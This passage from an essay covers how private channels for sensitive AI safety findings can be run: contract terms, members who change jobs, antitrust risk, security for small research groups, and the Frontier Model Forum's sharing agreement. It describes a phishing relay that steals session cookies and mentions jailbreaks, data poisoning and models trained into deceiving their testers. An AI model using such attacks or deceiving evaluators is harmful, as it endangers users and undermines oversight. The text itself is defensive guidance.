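Private channels need common terms for access, and existing definitions already conflict. RUSI adopted the three labels in Charnock and colleagues' January paper but defined them differently. An evaluator with AL1 access would see the model's unedited reasoning and standing instructions under the January paper's definitions, but would need AL2 access to see either under RUSI's. Two organisations that agreed on "AL1 access" could therefore mean different things by it, so a contract should list exactly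 what a member will see.

### What the contract has to settle

A membership contract turns the channel's rules into promises that a court can enforce. The usual NDA, like the Traffic Light Protocol, limits sharing but not use. A contract that covers findings like the training trick has to limit use too, for instance by allowing members to use a submission only to assess it, improve its safety, or protect their own systems.

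Its scope also needs exceptions. Contracts of this kind normally exempt much the same things as Ruthenis's norm, but a court can ask for proof that an exemption applies. Members would therefore need dated notes of their earlier work, and the channel would need a record of what each member opened. RUSI's suggested clauses add duties to destroy data, report a breach, and refrain from collecting a model's answers in order to copy the model.

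A release date stops being sensitive long before a recipe for a weapon does, so no single confidentiality period suits every finding. It is simplest to give each submission its own end date, with a default for submitters who don't choose one. Members also need to know whether their duties continue after they leave or the channel closes.

Government demands are a harder exception to confidentiality, because a private contract can't cancel a court order or a legal duty to report to a regulator. But the contract can require a member who receives such a demand to warn the submitter first, where the law allows, and to hand over no more than the demand covers. Submitters should know this before they send anything, because the channel can't promise total secrecy.

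Whistleblowers already have some protection. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, people can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. But much of what worries safety researchers is legal. A member might learn that a company plans to release a model with a serious flaw, and the release might be legal. RUSI proposes that evaluators tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours, and that contracts protect researchers who act in good faith. Its proposed clauses don't cover what the evaluator may do if the developer ignores the warning. A channel's contract should therefore name someone else the member can go to, such as a government AI institute, and protect members who do so from punishment.

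Contracts also create a risk for the people who sign them. A member might read one company's submission, later work for its rival, and help the rival develop a similar method. The first company could then claim that the member had passed on its secret. The rival might win by showing that its team found the method independently, but that would be easier if nobody on the team had seen the submission. This is the "tainting" that porby worried would keep company employees out of the hub. It affects honest members most, because they may have forgotten what they read and still have to prove that they didn't use it.

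One solution is a residuals clause, which lets people use whatever they remember without notes. This would protect members' careers but also let a member leave with the training trick, which is short enough to remember. The channel therefore can't use the clause for its most sensitive material. It could instead show members a harmless summary first, so that they can decline to read the rest. It could also ask submitting companies to promise not to sue over general knowledge. Keeping rivals' submissions apart would help too, and porby's plan already tied permissions to a reader's employer. None of these measures removes the risk entirely, so an independent researcher who hopes to work at an AI company might reasonably decide not to read some submissions.

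### When a member joins an AI company

Suppose a member who has read about the training trick accepts a job on the team that trains models at a leading AI company. The member will still know the trick, but the coordinator can close their account that day, ask them to delete their copies, and remind them in writing of what they promised. The coordinator can also tell the submitter, who may want to publish sooner or warn others.

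A member who changes jobs can help their new employer without ever mentioning what they learned in the channel. Someone who knows that a method works will be better at judging which experiments to run and which of their colleagues' ideas to support. Charnock and colleagues raise a milder version of this problem, in which evaluators who review several companies unintentionally carry practical know-how from one to another. A contract can hardly forbid members from using what they know to make better decisions, and nobody outside the company would see them doing it.

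A waiting period, like the one for bank examiners, would help with information that goes out of date, but it is difficult to impose on volunteers. Few people would give up a year's salary to read other people's drafts, and a small channel couldn't afford to compensate them. A waiting period may also be unenforceable. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor.

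A narrower option is for the member to stay out of one area of work at the new company for a fixed time. The employer would have to know which area, and naming it could reveal what the channel's members had found. A vague description, such as "methods for training small networks", might be enough, much as Conjecture's staff agreed on harmless descriptions of secret projects. The arrangement depends on the employer's goodwill, and a company with a deadline may not honour it for long.

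The people running the channel can at least find out about the move quickly. Members could promise to report a new job when they accept it. Some will forget or prefer not to, so access should lapse unless the member renews it and confirms where they work. If people change jobs at random times, a member who says nothing keeps access for six months on average under yearly renewal and about six weeks under quarterly renewal, which is still long enough to read everything.

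Most of the protection therefore has to come before anyone leaves, from limiting each secret to a few people and publishing it once the danger has passed. Refusing all employees of frontier companies would exclude their safety teams, who are among the people best placed to use the findings, and wouldn't stop members from joining those companies later. It seems more reasonable to treat joining a company as a change of role. Someone who joins its safety team might keep access to reports of flaws but lose access to anything that speeds up training.

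### When members work for rivals

Competition law restricts what employees of rival companies can discuss, even if nothing leaks. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, for example by fixing prices or limiting output, and the authorities worry that exchanging business plans makes such agreements easier. Leventov's consortium of labs would have faced this problem.

The closest official guidance is an April 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the Justice Department, properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. Its antitrust chief called this "an antitrust no-brainer" in *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks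 at the Pen and Pad Briefing*. The statement reaffirmed an October 2000 letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted to exchange details of attacks. The department had not objected, provided that the exchange covered only physical and computer security and barred discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation.

That last condition is a problem for alignment research. A company can describe a jailbreak without revealing anything about its next product, but the training trick would itself be a product innovation, as would many new ways of making models behave as intended. Rivals could exchange jailbreaks and stay close to what the authorities approved in 2014, but exchanging unpublished training methods would go well beyond it.

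The question became urgent after 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published his proposal to pace AI development, including the request for an antitrust waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. A legal analysis on Mondaq includes his remark and the views of two former officials. Lina Khan, a previous FTC chair, thought existing law was sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

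Stanley Woodward, who now heads that division, was more open to new guidance. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that the government was considering updating the cybersecurity guidelines to cover AI. Woodward offered to meet with any leading AI company and said that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

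Private citizens can sue too. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed the California lawsuit over the alleged slowdown agreement, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that a slowdown would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for an exemption. In November a federal judge refused a request by SpaceXAI, one of the companies sued, to separate itself from what appears to be the same case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That procedural ruling doesn't settle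 whether there was an illegal agreement.

The case matters for private channels even if the plaintiffs lose. They built it largely on public statements, and a channel between rivals would produce private ones. Plaintiffs in a similar case could ask the court to order the companies to hand over the channel's records. Members of a channel that includes rivals should therefore expect outsiders to read its minutes one day, which is another reason not to discuss business plans there.

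In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published competition experts' answers to a question about firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many of them wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought even the "no exemption" option went too far, because it seemed to invite courts to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, which a Supreme Court decision arguably rules out. At least one would accept an exemption. Because the question was about slowing releases, the experts' caution is less relevant to sharing a test result or a description of an attack.

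The Mondaq analysis treats sharing threat indicators, weaknesses in models, incident reports and defensive techniques as less legally risky than discussing release dates, spending on training, models' capabilities and the pace of innovation. The same finding can lead to either kind of conversation. If one company tells another that a common training method produces models that deceive their testers, it has shared a technical result, and each company can then decide for itself whether to delay its next model. If they agree that both will delay, they have limited competition, even if their reason is good. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that the US law on joint research gives only partial protection.

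A channel whose members compete with one another could reduce its antitrust risk with a few written rules. Members would share findings but make no joint decisions about products. A coordinator from outside the companies would remove release dates and spending from submissions before anyone else read them, and a lawyer would attend meetings. A group of leading companies that shuts out smaller competitors may also appear to be protecting its own position, and published admission criteria are easier to defend than choosing members through personal connections.

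The channel could also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a letter stating whether the department would challenge it, as the electricity institute did in 2000. A favourable letter would be useful evidence in court, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing.

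## Securing a small project

Contracts bind only the people who sign them, so a private channel also has to protect its accounts and files from outsiders, such as a thief who breaks into a member's email. Leading AI companies have security teams for this, but an independent research group may have five members, none of whom knows much about computer security.

### The aintelope case

Three people from Hamburg started aintelope in June 2022 to test whether a few built-in instincts would make simulated agents behave socially. In *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"*, they announced that they kept their code in a private online repository because of its potential impact, and asked readers what they thought of this. That October, a member asked on LessWrong how to secure the project as it grew. At the time, it had the private repository, a private Slack group, and some light vetting of people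 with access.

The member measured this against four levels of "operational security" that Yudkowsky had proposed for projects trying to build very general AI:

- **Token:** Random people can't wander through the building.
- **Improving:** Your little brother can't steal the work. The project encrypts its material, and members work in separate groups and sign NDAs.
- **Adequate:** Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. Everyone passes checks like those for a government security clearance, and the code runs on computers with no outside connection, in a guarded room.
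- **Excellent:** Security matches that of the military. Yudkowsky found it hard to see how a project could try for this without doing itself more harm than good.

The member put aintelope at the token level and asked for resources at each level. One commenter advised ignoring the levels, because attackers look for a weak point, so security doesn't improve smoothly as a project adds measures. The commenter said the project should first decide why it cared about security and how much money, effort and disruption to its work it would accept. It should then write a threat model, which states what a project protects, from whom, and how attackers might get it. Spending on each item should match the loss if it leaked and how easy it is to attack.

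The commenter was right about a project of this size. Yudkowsky was worried about intelligence agencies stealing the code for a very powerful AI, and his levels jump from a little brother to a major government. Most of the people likely to harm a small project, such as criminals and former members, fall between the two. A project could encrypt its files, collect signed NDAs and reach the "improving" level, and still lose everything because one member typed a password into a fake login page.

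The commenter also suggested deciding in advance which events would prompt the project to take security more seriously. A new project has little worth stealing, but as it grows, it becomes a better target and its founders know each new member less well.

By February 2024 aintelope had agreed to use Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had written an information hazard policy, according to its *aintelope project update*. It also planned to use a password manager, which creates and stores a different password for every account. That is late for such a basic step, since the University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Experts* puts unique passwords first and updating devices second. But aintelope ran entirely on volunteer work until September 2023, so its members had to do any security work before then in their spare time.

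### Attacks on people who work on AI

The best-documented attacks in the field are on AI companies and policy experts. In May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group emailed fewer than 10 people connected to one leading US AI organisation, hoping to install malware on their devices, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). That October, OpenAI said that a group with apparent ties to China had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed its staff customer support requests with malicious attachments. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's existing security controls had stopped the attempt.

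People running a private research channel should expect something closer to a 2026 campaign that the security company Proofpoint attributes to a China-aligned group it calls TA419. In February someone from the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the "Military Integration of Claude". In July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and invited people to join an AI policy committee that didn't exist (Help Net Security, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*, 2026).

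The first emails contained no malicious links, so an email filter had little to catch. Only people who replied got a link, which led to an imitation of Microsoft's file-sharing service and then to a fake login window. Whatever the victim typed was passed to the real Microsoft site, so the one-time code that many services require after a password still worked. The attackers could then keep the session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser logged in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, the attackers' software also accepted the "Keep me signed in" option, which makes the stolen login last longer.

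One target was Alex Engler, who heads a research centre on technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania. He told Reuters, in *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, that the message "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked other people in the field and learned that it was fake. Proofpoint counted fewer than 10 targets and thought the attackers were interested in US policymaking as well as technology.

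No public report seems to describe a similar attack on a small alignment group. That is weak evidence that such groups are safe, since a small group may not notice an attack and has little reason to publicise one. The method would work well against such a group, because strangers often ask its members to comment on drafts. If a group holds a company's confidential test results, they could also be easier to steal from the group than from the company.

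Other attackers won't know or care what the project does. *Security*, a guide for research software projects, says that most such projects face almost only opportunistic threats. For example, a stranger might find an access key in published code and use it to run computing jobs at the project's expense. Criminals also imitate ChatGPT, Claude and other AI services to steal logins or install malicious software, according to Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026). People who try every new AI tool are obvious targets.

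### A threat model for five people

Suppose five people study how AI models behave under unusual conditions. They have a private code repository, a chat workspace, hosted AI assistants that read and write code, and computers rented by the hour for experiments. They also hold two sensitive findings: a training trick like the one in porby's story and unpublished test results that an AI company gave them under an NDA.

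The first-year costs in this table are rough guesses that assume $30 per hardware key and $5 per person per month for a password manager.

| What to protect | Likely attacker | Cheapest attack | Main control | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and other accounts | Phisher | Send a link to a fake login page | Two hardware keys for each person, and a password manager | $600 and 10 hours |
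| Laptops | Thief or ordinary criminal | Take one from a café, or offer a fake AI tool for download | Disk encryption, automatic updates, and downloads only from official sites | 5 hours |
| Code and the company's test results | Former member, or someone with a stolen login | Copy the whole repository in a few minutes | Separate repositories, with access only for those who need it and a check every quarter | 8 hours |
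| Software packages the code relies on | Criminal who takes over a popular package | Publish a malicious update and wait for people to install it | Fixed versions, and a wait of several days before most updates | 16 hours |
| Chat history | Anyone with one member's login | Search years of messages for secrets and passwords | Signal for sensitive conversations, and automatic deletion elsewhere | 3 hours |
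| Rented computers | Criminal who wants free computing | Find an access key in code that a member made public | Keys kept out of the code, and a spending limit | 6 hours |
| The training trick | Rival, curious colleague or employee of a hosted service | Read it in a shared document or an AI assistant's records | One encrypted folder, closed to AI assistants, and a list of who knows | 4 hours |
| The ability to keep working | Ransomware gang, which locks files and demands payment | Encrypt the laptops and delete the online copies | Two encrypted drives, never both connected, and a test that the files can be restored | $200 and 8 hours |

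The total is $800 and 60 hours, or 12 hours a person. The estimate leaves out the daily inconvenience, which is harder to measure and is probably a bigger reason people give up.

A project can compare each control with the loss it prevents. Suppose hardware keys cut the yearly chance of a stolen account from 5% to 1%, and a stolen account would take 500 hours to put right. The keys would save 20 hours a year on average, so they are worth 10 hours and $600 to most projects. Now suppose that doing all sensitive work on a computer with no internet connection would add 200 hours of work a year and cut the chance of losing the training trick from 2% to 1%. That makes sense only if losing the trick would do more damage than losing 20,000 hours of work.

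A leak might hurt the project, but most of the damage would fall on other people. The secret is an exfohazard, meaning information that is harmful if it spreads, so a project that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting it. A funder, or whoever gave the project the secret, has reason to ask for more protection than the members would choose.

### Accounts and devices

Email should come first, because whoever controls a person's email can reset most of their other passwords. The TA419 attack shows why the kind of second login step matters. A person can type a code from a phone app into a fake site as easily as into a real one. A passkey or hardware key works only with the web address where its owner registered it, so it fails on a fake site. *Best Practices Guide* (Agterhoek, Bointon and colleagues, 2026) ranks hardware keys first, then passkeys built into a device, then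 apps that generate codes, and recommends codes by text message only as a last resort.

Each person needs two security keys so that losing one doesn't lock them out. Members should also turn off weaker login methods, such as text-message codes, where a service allows it, because an attacker can otherwise use those instead. Keys don't help if malware on a laptop copies the session cookie after login, so updates and careful downloading matter too.

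Attackers can also get into an account without knowing its password. *Security* describes callers who trigger a password reset, pretend to be technical support, and ask the victim to read out the confirmation code. Some services invite people to "sign in with" an existing account and then ask for broad permissions. *Not Getting Hacked* (2022) advises reading these requests carefully, and the same advice applies to any AI assistant that asks to connect to a member's email or files.

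People can no longer spot a fake message by its bad grammar, because AI tools write fluent messages tailored to the reader. Agterhoek and colleagues recommend checking the sender's identity through a separate channel, as Engler did. A research group can make it a rule that nobody sends an unpublished finding in reply to an email until they have spoken to the supposed sender by phone or on Signal.

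Experts disagree about antivirus software. The Maryland ranking puts it third, just after updating devices. Agterhoek and colleagues think it adds little for people who follow their other advice. They warn that it can read almost every file on a computer and may upload suspicious ones to its maker, which is a drawback for anyone holding a sensitive finding. They consider the protection built into Windows and macOS good enough for everyday use, and relying on it also saves a small project money.

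### Access rights and borrowed software

Most of the remaining protection comes from giving people and programs access only to what they need. The five could keep the company's test results in a repository that only two of them can open, while all five share the ordinary code. A program that only runs tests doesn't need permission to delete files or rent computers, and an AI assistant that helps with one experiment doesn't need access to the other repositories.

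If someone accidentally publishes an access key, the group should replace it at once, even if they delete the post within a minute. Automated scanners search public repositories for such keys.

Research code also relies on hundreds of packages written by strangers, and any update to one of them can bring in malicious code. A commenter who had worked in this area of security suggested refusing any version less than about five days old, because other people usually discover a malicious one within days or weeks. They guessed that this would prevent 90% of such attacks. They also advised stopping packages from running scripts during installation.

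When a member leaves, the others should close that person's accounts the same day and replace every password and key the group shared. This takes perhaps two hours with a password manager and a list of accounts, but without them the group can't be sure it has finished. The former member will still remember the training trick, so the group has to rely on whatever that person promised when joining.

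### What each hosted service can read

A private repository is private from the public, but the company that hosts it can read it. One person who answered the aintelope question pointed out that thousands of people work for GitHub, where aintelope kept its code. Hosted services differ a lot in what they can see:

| Service | What its operator can read | How to reduce this |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | All the code, its full history and members' comments | Encrypt the few sensitive files before uploading them |
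| Chat workspace | All messages and files, which the workspace's administrators may also be able to export | Delete messages automatically, and move sensitive conversations elsewhere |
| Hosted AI assistant | Every question, and every file the assistant opens | Keep sensitive folders out of its reach, or run an open-weight model instead |
| Rented computers | Anything on the disk, and in principle whatever the machine is working on | Delete the disk after each experiment |
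| Signal | Phone numbers and the date an account last connected, but not messages | Set messages to disappear, since each recipient's phone still holds a copy |

AI assistants are the most awkward case for safety research because a member who asks one to improve the code for the training trick sends the trick to an AI company, and AI companies are among the organisations best placed to use it. Business contracts usually forbid the company to train its models on customers' data, and misusing a customer's idea would be risky for the company, but the project cannot check whether the company keeps its promise. Running an open-weight model on the group's own machine is the safest way to get help with the trick, though the help will be somewhat worse.

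The group could also run its own code server. Two answers to aintelope's question discussed this or other ways to avoid relying on hosts. One suggested a plain server that only stores code, but warned that securing it would take a lot of work. Someone who had worked at two large technology companies instead advised small companies to use Google's business accounts, strongest account protection, simple laptops and rented computers, and thought this would give them 80% to 90% of the practical protection that Google's own staff have.

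The second piece of advice is better for most groups of five. Google can read much of what they store, but it is much less likely than a careless volunteer to leave a server unprotected. The group can encrypt the few files Google shouldn't see.

The company's location also matters. *Now is a good time to update your threat model*, a forum post addressed to organisations that keep their communications in the United States, says that US spy agencies have had on-demand access to data held by US companies and that AI has made it cheap to read and assess every message. A European project might prefer a European host, but moving there would only change which government can demand the data.

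### LessWrong's warning and the argument about deletion

Much private talk about AI safety happens in messages and shared drafts on LessWrong. In April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws, a member of the LessWrong team told users not to treat the site as a hardened platform. The small team runs the site much like an early startup and often chooses speed over security. It treats some data as private "in a social sense" but doesn't set out to store sensitive information. The team asked users to keep highly sensitive material out of drafts and messages, and to replace any password or access key they had ever put there.

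The team didn't consider LessWrong a valuable target. It thought a break-in would most likely lead to an automated search of the database for passwords and keys to sell or use. It had no immediate plans to change anything, and said that permanently deleting users' data on request would take many months of engineering work. For long-standing users with a good reason, it might delete particular messages after giving the other people in the conversation time to save them.

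Gwern, a well-known writer on AI, thought this too complacent. He argued that leaks are irreversible and that the best open models are usually no more than a year behind the best private ones, so attackers would soon have models with similar abilities and no safeguards. He proposed emailing everyone a copy of their messages, deleting all messages from before 2026 within a month, and then deleting any conversation after a year without activity.

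Another commenter avoids services that delete data, and would be very sad to return after a year or two and find everything gone. Gwern replied that he would rather lose his messages than see them released, and that the people he had written to would probably agree. The commenter found the plan less bad once it included a copy, but still too annoying. They put the chance of a hacker publishing everyone's messages below 5%, because the messages would be legally risky to publish and not very interesting. They thought password theft was more likely.

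For LessWrong as a whole, a 5% chance of exposure may not justify deleting years of conversations. The balance is different for messages about a sensitive finding, which usually lose their value to the people talking within weeks, while the harm from exposing them may last for years. A private channel can set a short deletion date from the start, so that nobody expects to keep the messages. One commenter suggested that LessWrong users meet people on the site and use Signal to discuss anything sensitive.

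Deleting messages also limits what a court can obtain from the group. But the group must stop deleting once it receives or expects a legal demand, because destroying evidence can be a crime. A sensible rule is to delete discussions but keep the list of who knows a secret and the dated notes that prove a member had an idea independently, since these records become more useful once a dispute starts.

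### Backups

A message deleted from the chat may survive in a backup. The group should therefore decide how long to keep backups, or leave its most sensitive conversations out of them.

Ransomware is the main reason to have backups. A folder that synchronises with an online service gives little protection, since the service may overwrite the good files with the locked ones. An online backup is better, but someone with the owner's password can usually delete it. A few companies offer storage that even the account's owner can't erase for a set period, though it costs more and takes some skill to set up. A cheap alternative is to use two drives and swap them every month, so that one is always unplugged and a remote attacker can't reach it.

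Both drives need encryption because they can be lost or stolen. Two members should know where to find the password. In a volunteer project, backups are most likely to fail because somebody stopped making them. Agterhoek and colleagues suggest testing once a year that the files can be restored.

### What AI-found flaws change

By April 2026, finding serious software flaws had become much easier. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found 500 of them using Claude Opus 4.6 and a short script. The script prompted the model to look for a flaw in each file of a program in turn, then to check each report. Nearly all the reports that passed this check were genuine.

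LessWrong commenters disagreed about what this meant for a small site. One with security experience argued that such models find flaws in source code, and that nobody could simply tell one to break into a website. Another, who had tried almost exactly that on LessWrong, replied that the latest models had found real weaknesses. The first commenter hadn't known that LessWrong's code is public, and agreed that this was a reason for concern.

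A project with private code is less exposed, but most of the software it runs is public. According to an essay on Bruce Schneier's security blog, open-source software, including the libraries inside commercial products, is likely to be targeted most because flaws are easier to find in source code, but AI tools will probably soon be good enough to find flaws in commercial software without seeing the code. Iranian and Chinese hackers are also using AI to launch far more attacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* (2026). The same newsletter discusses an attack on Hugging Face, which many small AI teams use to download models and data.

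For a group of five, the first consequence is that updates become more urgent. Attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw, and AI can help them do it. This urgency conflicts with the rule of waiting five days before installing new versions. The group can resolve most of the conflict by immediately installing security fixes for browsers, phones and operating systems, which large companies test, and waiting five days only for ordinary updates to research packages. If a package has a serious known flaw, somebody has to decide whether waiting or updating is riskier.

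A small team's limited time also counts against running a server. A big hosting company has people who can fix a new flaw at any hour, while aintelope's volunteers had jobs and families. Being obscure protects a small project less than it used to, because attackers can repeat an automated attack on the next small target with almost no effort.

Small teams that could never have afforded a professional code review can now ask a model to look for flaws file by file, as Carlini did. This review will miss mistakes outside the code, such as a folder that anyone on the internet can open.

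### Attackers the project can't stop

A small group has no real defence against an intelligence agency that wants its work. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sold governments Pegasus, software that could take full control of an iPhone without its owner touching anything. One person who asked security professionals, including some who worked for the US and Israeli governments, reported strong agreement that no feasible spending protects a network against a determined attack by an advanced government. In their view, anyone who needs that much protection can't put the secret on a computer at all.

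Two people in the group could discuss the training trick in person, with their phones in another room, and write nothing down, at least for a while. They couldn't test it, so this makes sense only for an idea they have decided not to pursue.

The group cannot stop someone who uses force, a court that can demand its files, or a member who photographs the screen. It can only limit what they get by holding less material and showing each item to fewer people. Hosted services can still read anything the group leaves unencrypted.

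One commenter on the security of AI research thought that spying accounts for only a small share of the capabilities research that passes between people, and Porby similarly said that a rival could hire someone more easily than kidnap them. If they are right, the group should worry more about casual conversation and job changes than about spies. The TA419 campaign is still a reason not to dismiss foreign intelligence entirely, though a $30 security key would probably have defeated the fake login page it relied on.

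The group should also plan for an attack that succeeds. *Security* recommends replacing the affected passwords and keys immediately, without waiting to understand the full problem, and then telling people exactly what was exposed and when. Members should agree in advance who does this and how to reach everyone if the attacker controls the chat workspace. In a private channel, the people to tell include whoever confided the finding, since they may need to publish a warning or a defence sooner than planned.

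### RAND's security levels

The research organisation RAND has published the most detailed security levels for AI. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. They matched each level to a type of attacker and identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. In FAR.AI's talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, the speaker explained that the first level stops amateurs, the third stops organised criminals or insiders, and the fifth is for an organisation that a government has made its top target. The speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing the second level and moving to the third.

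A five-person project seldom has weights worth stealing, since it mostly uses other people's models, but it does have ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, which is exactly what the training trick is. It identifies 44 ways to steal or leak an insight and notes that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. Weights are large files that can stay on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across laptops, documents, messages and people's heads.

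Yudkowsky used his levels to describe what a project should achieve. In RAND's levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and leave each organisation to decide whether the insight is worth that effort. A group can therefore write its threat model first and then look up the measures, as the commenter recommended to aintelope.

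The first two levels are mostly basic precautions and established practice, and they fit a small project well. The controls in the table largely overlap with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that these levels impose a minimal burden, but they were thinking of organisations with technical staff. For five volunteers the burden is about 60 hours in the first year.

The third level adds formal labels for information, a programme to watch for dishonest insiders, separate networks and checks on suppliers. A small project can adopt the labels and do a simple form of supplier checking by pinning its software versions. Separate accounts and repositories can partly replace separate networks. An insider programme makes little sense for a group of five friends, who would be monitoring themselves.

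A small project cannot reach the top two levels. They can involve isolated rooms that block computers' electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures may need a government's help and years of preparation. The measures would also remove most of what makes an independent group useful, such as its freedom to talk to anyone.

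The most useful idea for a small project is to limit where complete insights are kept and who knows them, which is also the central idea of RAND's scheme. Conjecture's secret projects worked on the same principle. If only two of the five people know a secret, it is less likely to slip out, and the group has to protect it on two laptops instead of five. In a team this small, the other three will notice that something is going on, so this works only if they accept not being told.

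The specialists RAND consulted judged it highly feasible for even the least capable attackers to recruit or deceive people, or to exploit weaknesses in an organisation's staff and procedures. These are judgements, not counts of actual leaks. If they are right, the 60 hours of technical work address only part of the project's risk, and what members say at conferences deserves as much attention as their passwords.

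### Shared help with security

Small safety projects can find little security help designed for them. The aintelope member also wanted to fix this, and asked people to post the best resource for each level so that other alignment projects could use the list. The replies offered good advice but few resources, and the member posted an invented example of an answer.

Most security work connected with AI safety is for the large companies. Abbey Chaver of the funder Coefficient Giving estimated that about 120 people had made significant contributions to securing AI infrastructure against catastrophic risks, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. Their work includes protecting weights and algorithms from theft and containing AI systems that act against their operators. Coefficient Giving offers grants for such work, and an organisation called Heron advises people on careers in it, but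 neither would pay someone to set up a volunteer group's accounts.

Some help is informal. In 2022 a member of Anthropic's security team and an AI governance researcher publicly invited organisations that were starting to think about security to contact them, but two people with full-time jobs can help only a few groups this way.

A better model comes from outside AI safety. The guide by Agterhoek and colleagues, who are professional security testers, began in 2020 as a starter document for small internet projects funded through the European programme NGI Zero. They updated it in March 2026 to cover new threats. AI safety funders could give their grantees the same guide, since almost nothing in it is specific to internet projects, but they would need to add a page on AI assistants and on findings that could harm other people.

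Funders could also pay a specialist to do the setup. If each setup took 20 hours, 20 projects would take 400 hours, or about a quarter of a working year. A specialist who kept access to all 20 projects would be a better target for attackers than any single group, so they should hand over every account to the members and remove their own access before moving on to the next project.

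## Channels that exist, and what they carry

Several organisations now accept sensitive AI safety findings or plan to. Most of them took their methods from computer security, where people have long reported flaws to software makers in private, so they mainly handle reports of flaws, attacks and accidents. They differ a lot in who may submit a finding, who reads it, and what the submitter may publish afterwards.

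### The Frontier Model Forum

The most developed channel between AI companies belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. It covers three kinds of information about the most advanced models:

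- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including who might be behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

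Only members can send or receive information through the Frontier Model Forum's channel. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six that took part in the first stage: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Unlike the Traffic Light Protocol, the agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. It permits nine uses, including improving safeguards, writing safety tests, fixing a company's own systems and doing safety research. A company may use what it learns to train a model if the aim is to close a safety gap. But nobody outside the companies can check whether they respect these limits.

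In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses, and to build sets of test questions. In May the Forum said the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gave no example.

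The Forum has published no figures on how many items members have shared, which companies shared them, or how quickly anyone fixed a flaw as a result. The only evidence that the channel works is therefore the Forum's own description. Totals for the whole group would be of little use to an attacker, so the danger of the material doesn't explain why the Forum hasn't published them. Companies may be reluctant because one that shares many jailbreaks could look less safe than one that shares none, but group totals would avoid that problem.

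The Forum's public descriptions also don't set a rule for what a member may publish after sharing something, but membership evidently doesn't rule out publication. While the Forum was still preparing the agreement, Anthropic published several jailbreaking weaknesses and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, and the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

The best outside confirmation that companies use the Forum comes from an April 2026 Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. It reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can reproduce much of the other model's ability at far lower cost. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and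 the Forum declined to comment.

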